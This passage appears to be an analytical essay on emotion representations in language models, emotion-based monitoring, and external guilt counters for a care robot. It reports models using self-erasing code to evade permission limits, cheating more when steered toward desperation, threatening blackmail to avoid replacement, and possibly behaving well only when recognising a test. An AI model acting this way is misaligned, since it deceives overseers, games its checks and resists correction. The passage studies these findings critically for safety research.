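The same report found that, in other tests, positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more likely, while negative ones made the model pause and reason before acting. A monitor that treated every negative emotion as a warning would have flagged the wrong emotions in those tests.

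The most worrying cases involved concealment. In one, the model used self-erasing code to get round a restriction on its permissions. Anthropic examined these cases with other tools and published no emotion readings for them. Peiris's note proposes taking those readings but doesn't do so. If they stayed flat while signs of concealment were strong, emotion monitoring would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour.

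One published figure gives a hint. The internal feature for unsafe code had a similarity of only about 0.13 to its nearest emotion vectors, where 1 means the same direction. Squaring that gives about 0.017, so any one of those vectors captures less than 2 per cent of the feature, although all 171 together could capture more. (The squaring is a calculation from the published figure.)

However, steering with desperation made the model cheat far more, so Peiris goes too far in writing that it changed the model's tone "but not the behavioural outcome". The vector may well represent something other than desperation, but changing it changed what the model did. The text in which the model cheated showed no clear signs of emotion, so an overseer who read only the text would have had less warning than one who also read the activations.

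### Does good conduct need character?

Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that emotion representations can't ensure good conduct by themselves. Aristotle distinguished people who do the right thing against their inclinations from people whose feelings and reasons agree. Both may behave the same way in a test. Zare worries that a model can also pass for the wrong reasons, such as recognising that it is being tested, and behave differently once conditions change.

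In Zare's account, an artificial system needs something it can actually lose, such as battery charge, to have a stable character. Text describing a loss isn't enough. The system's past must also change how it evaluates new situations, which requires more than retrieving old notes. Finally, it needs a lasting model of itself that connects this history to its values. Current language models have emotion representations but don't meet these conditions, so their emotional episodes don't build up into dependable dispositions.

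The best reply is that reliable conduct may not need this kind of character. Training can create stable tendencies without giving a model a life history. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the training that turned Sonnet 4.5 into an assistant made it more reflective and brooding and less playful and spiteful. The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally charged questions (a correlation of 0.90). They also suggest that lasting activity may be the wrong thing to look for in a model that can consult earlier text when needed.

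Giving a system something to lose could make it more dangerous. In the blackmail test, just reading that it would be replaced sometimes led the model to threaten someone to prevent it. Zare accepts that a self-preserving system can be dangerous, that a stable character can be a bad one, and that character doesn't replace oversight or governance.

The reply shows that character isn't obviously necessary, but a consistent emotional tone falls far short of consistently good conduct. A fairly small push towards desperation more than tripled the rate of blackmail. This isn't decisive evidence against character, since a drug can make a decent person behave badly. Zare proposes a fairer test, which is to disturb a system for some time and see whether it returns to appropriate behaviour once the disturbance stops. The experiment would need a second system that behaves equally well in ordinary tests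 but only because of its instructions. Recovery alone wouldn't show good character, because a system could return just as reliably to bad behaviour.

### Putting a guilt variable around a language model

A designer could also add an explicit emotion variable outside the model. Suppose a language model controls the care robot, and a separate program keeps a guilt total. The program raises the total after each confirmed intrusion and blocks the command to open closed doors once the total passes a limit.

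This would provide a lasting record of harm and a firm limit, neither of which the learned vectors provide. It would also work regardless of the model's internal emotions. But penalty points would achieve the same thing, as with the helicopter.

The designer must also decide whether to show the total to the model. If the prompt says "your guilt is 0.8", that emotional text may itself affect the model in ways that are hard to predict. If the designer hides the total, the model may keep retrying a blocked action without knowing why it fails. In the coding tests, the desperation reading rose as attempts failed, and artificially raising desperation increased cheating. A program that only blocks commands might therefore push the model to look for a way round it. None of these experiments tested such a program with a language model, but it would be sensible for each refusal to offer a permitted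 alternative, such as calling a carer.

In Ferreira's September 2026 proposal, an emotion-like appraisal sets the agent's priorities but doesn't decide what it is allowed to do. The appraisal also determines how ready the agent is to respond, and the agent starts to act only when this readiness passes a context-dependent threshold. Two checks that don't learn limit what the agent may sense and review its actions before they affect the outside world. The agent can learn what deserves attention, but its constraints can change only with explicit approval.

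The design would also record readiness and the threshold when the agent does nothing. Without this record, a missed rescue would leave little to inspect. With it, a carer could see, for example, that the robot detected the thud but didn't act because its readiness was 0.3 and the threshold was 0.5. But the check can block actions and can't start them, so an urgent duty, such as responding to a possible fall, shouldn't have to wait for the appraisal.

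Much also depends on what computes the appraisal. A short formula would be easy to inspect but could miss situations its designer hadn't foreseen. A language model would cover more situations, but emotional wording could influence the number it produced. The log would record that number, say 0.3, but not what led to it. Ferreira calls the appraisal layer "itself an attack surface".

Researchers have tested the effects of steering a model's emotions, prompting it with emotional words, or asking it to report how it feels. None of these studies compares a language-model agent with and without an explicit affect layer, and Ferreira's design has no experimental results yet. A useful trial would give the same agent the same falls and false alarms with no counter, with a guilt counter, and with an identical counter named "incident points". The model would see the counter in half the runs. The name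 couldn't affect the model when the counter was hidden, so any consistent difference between the two counters when they were visible would come from the word "guilt".
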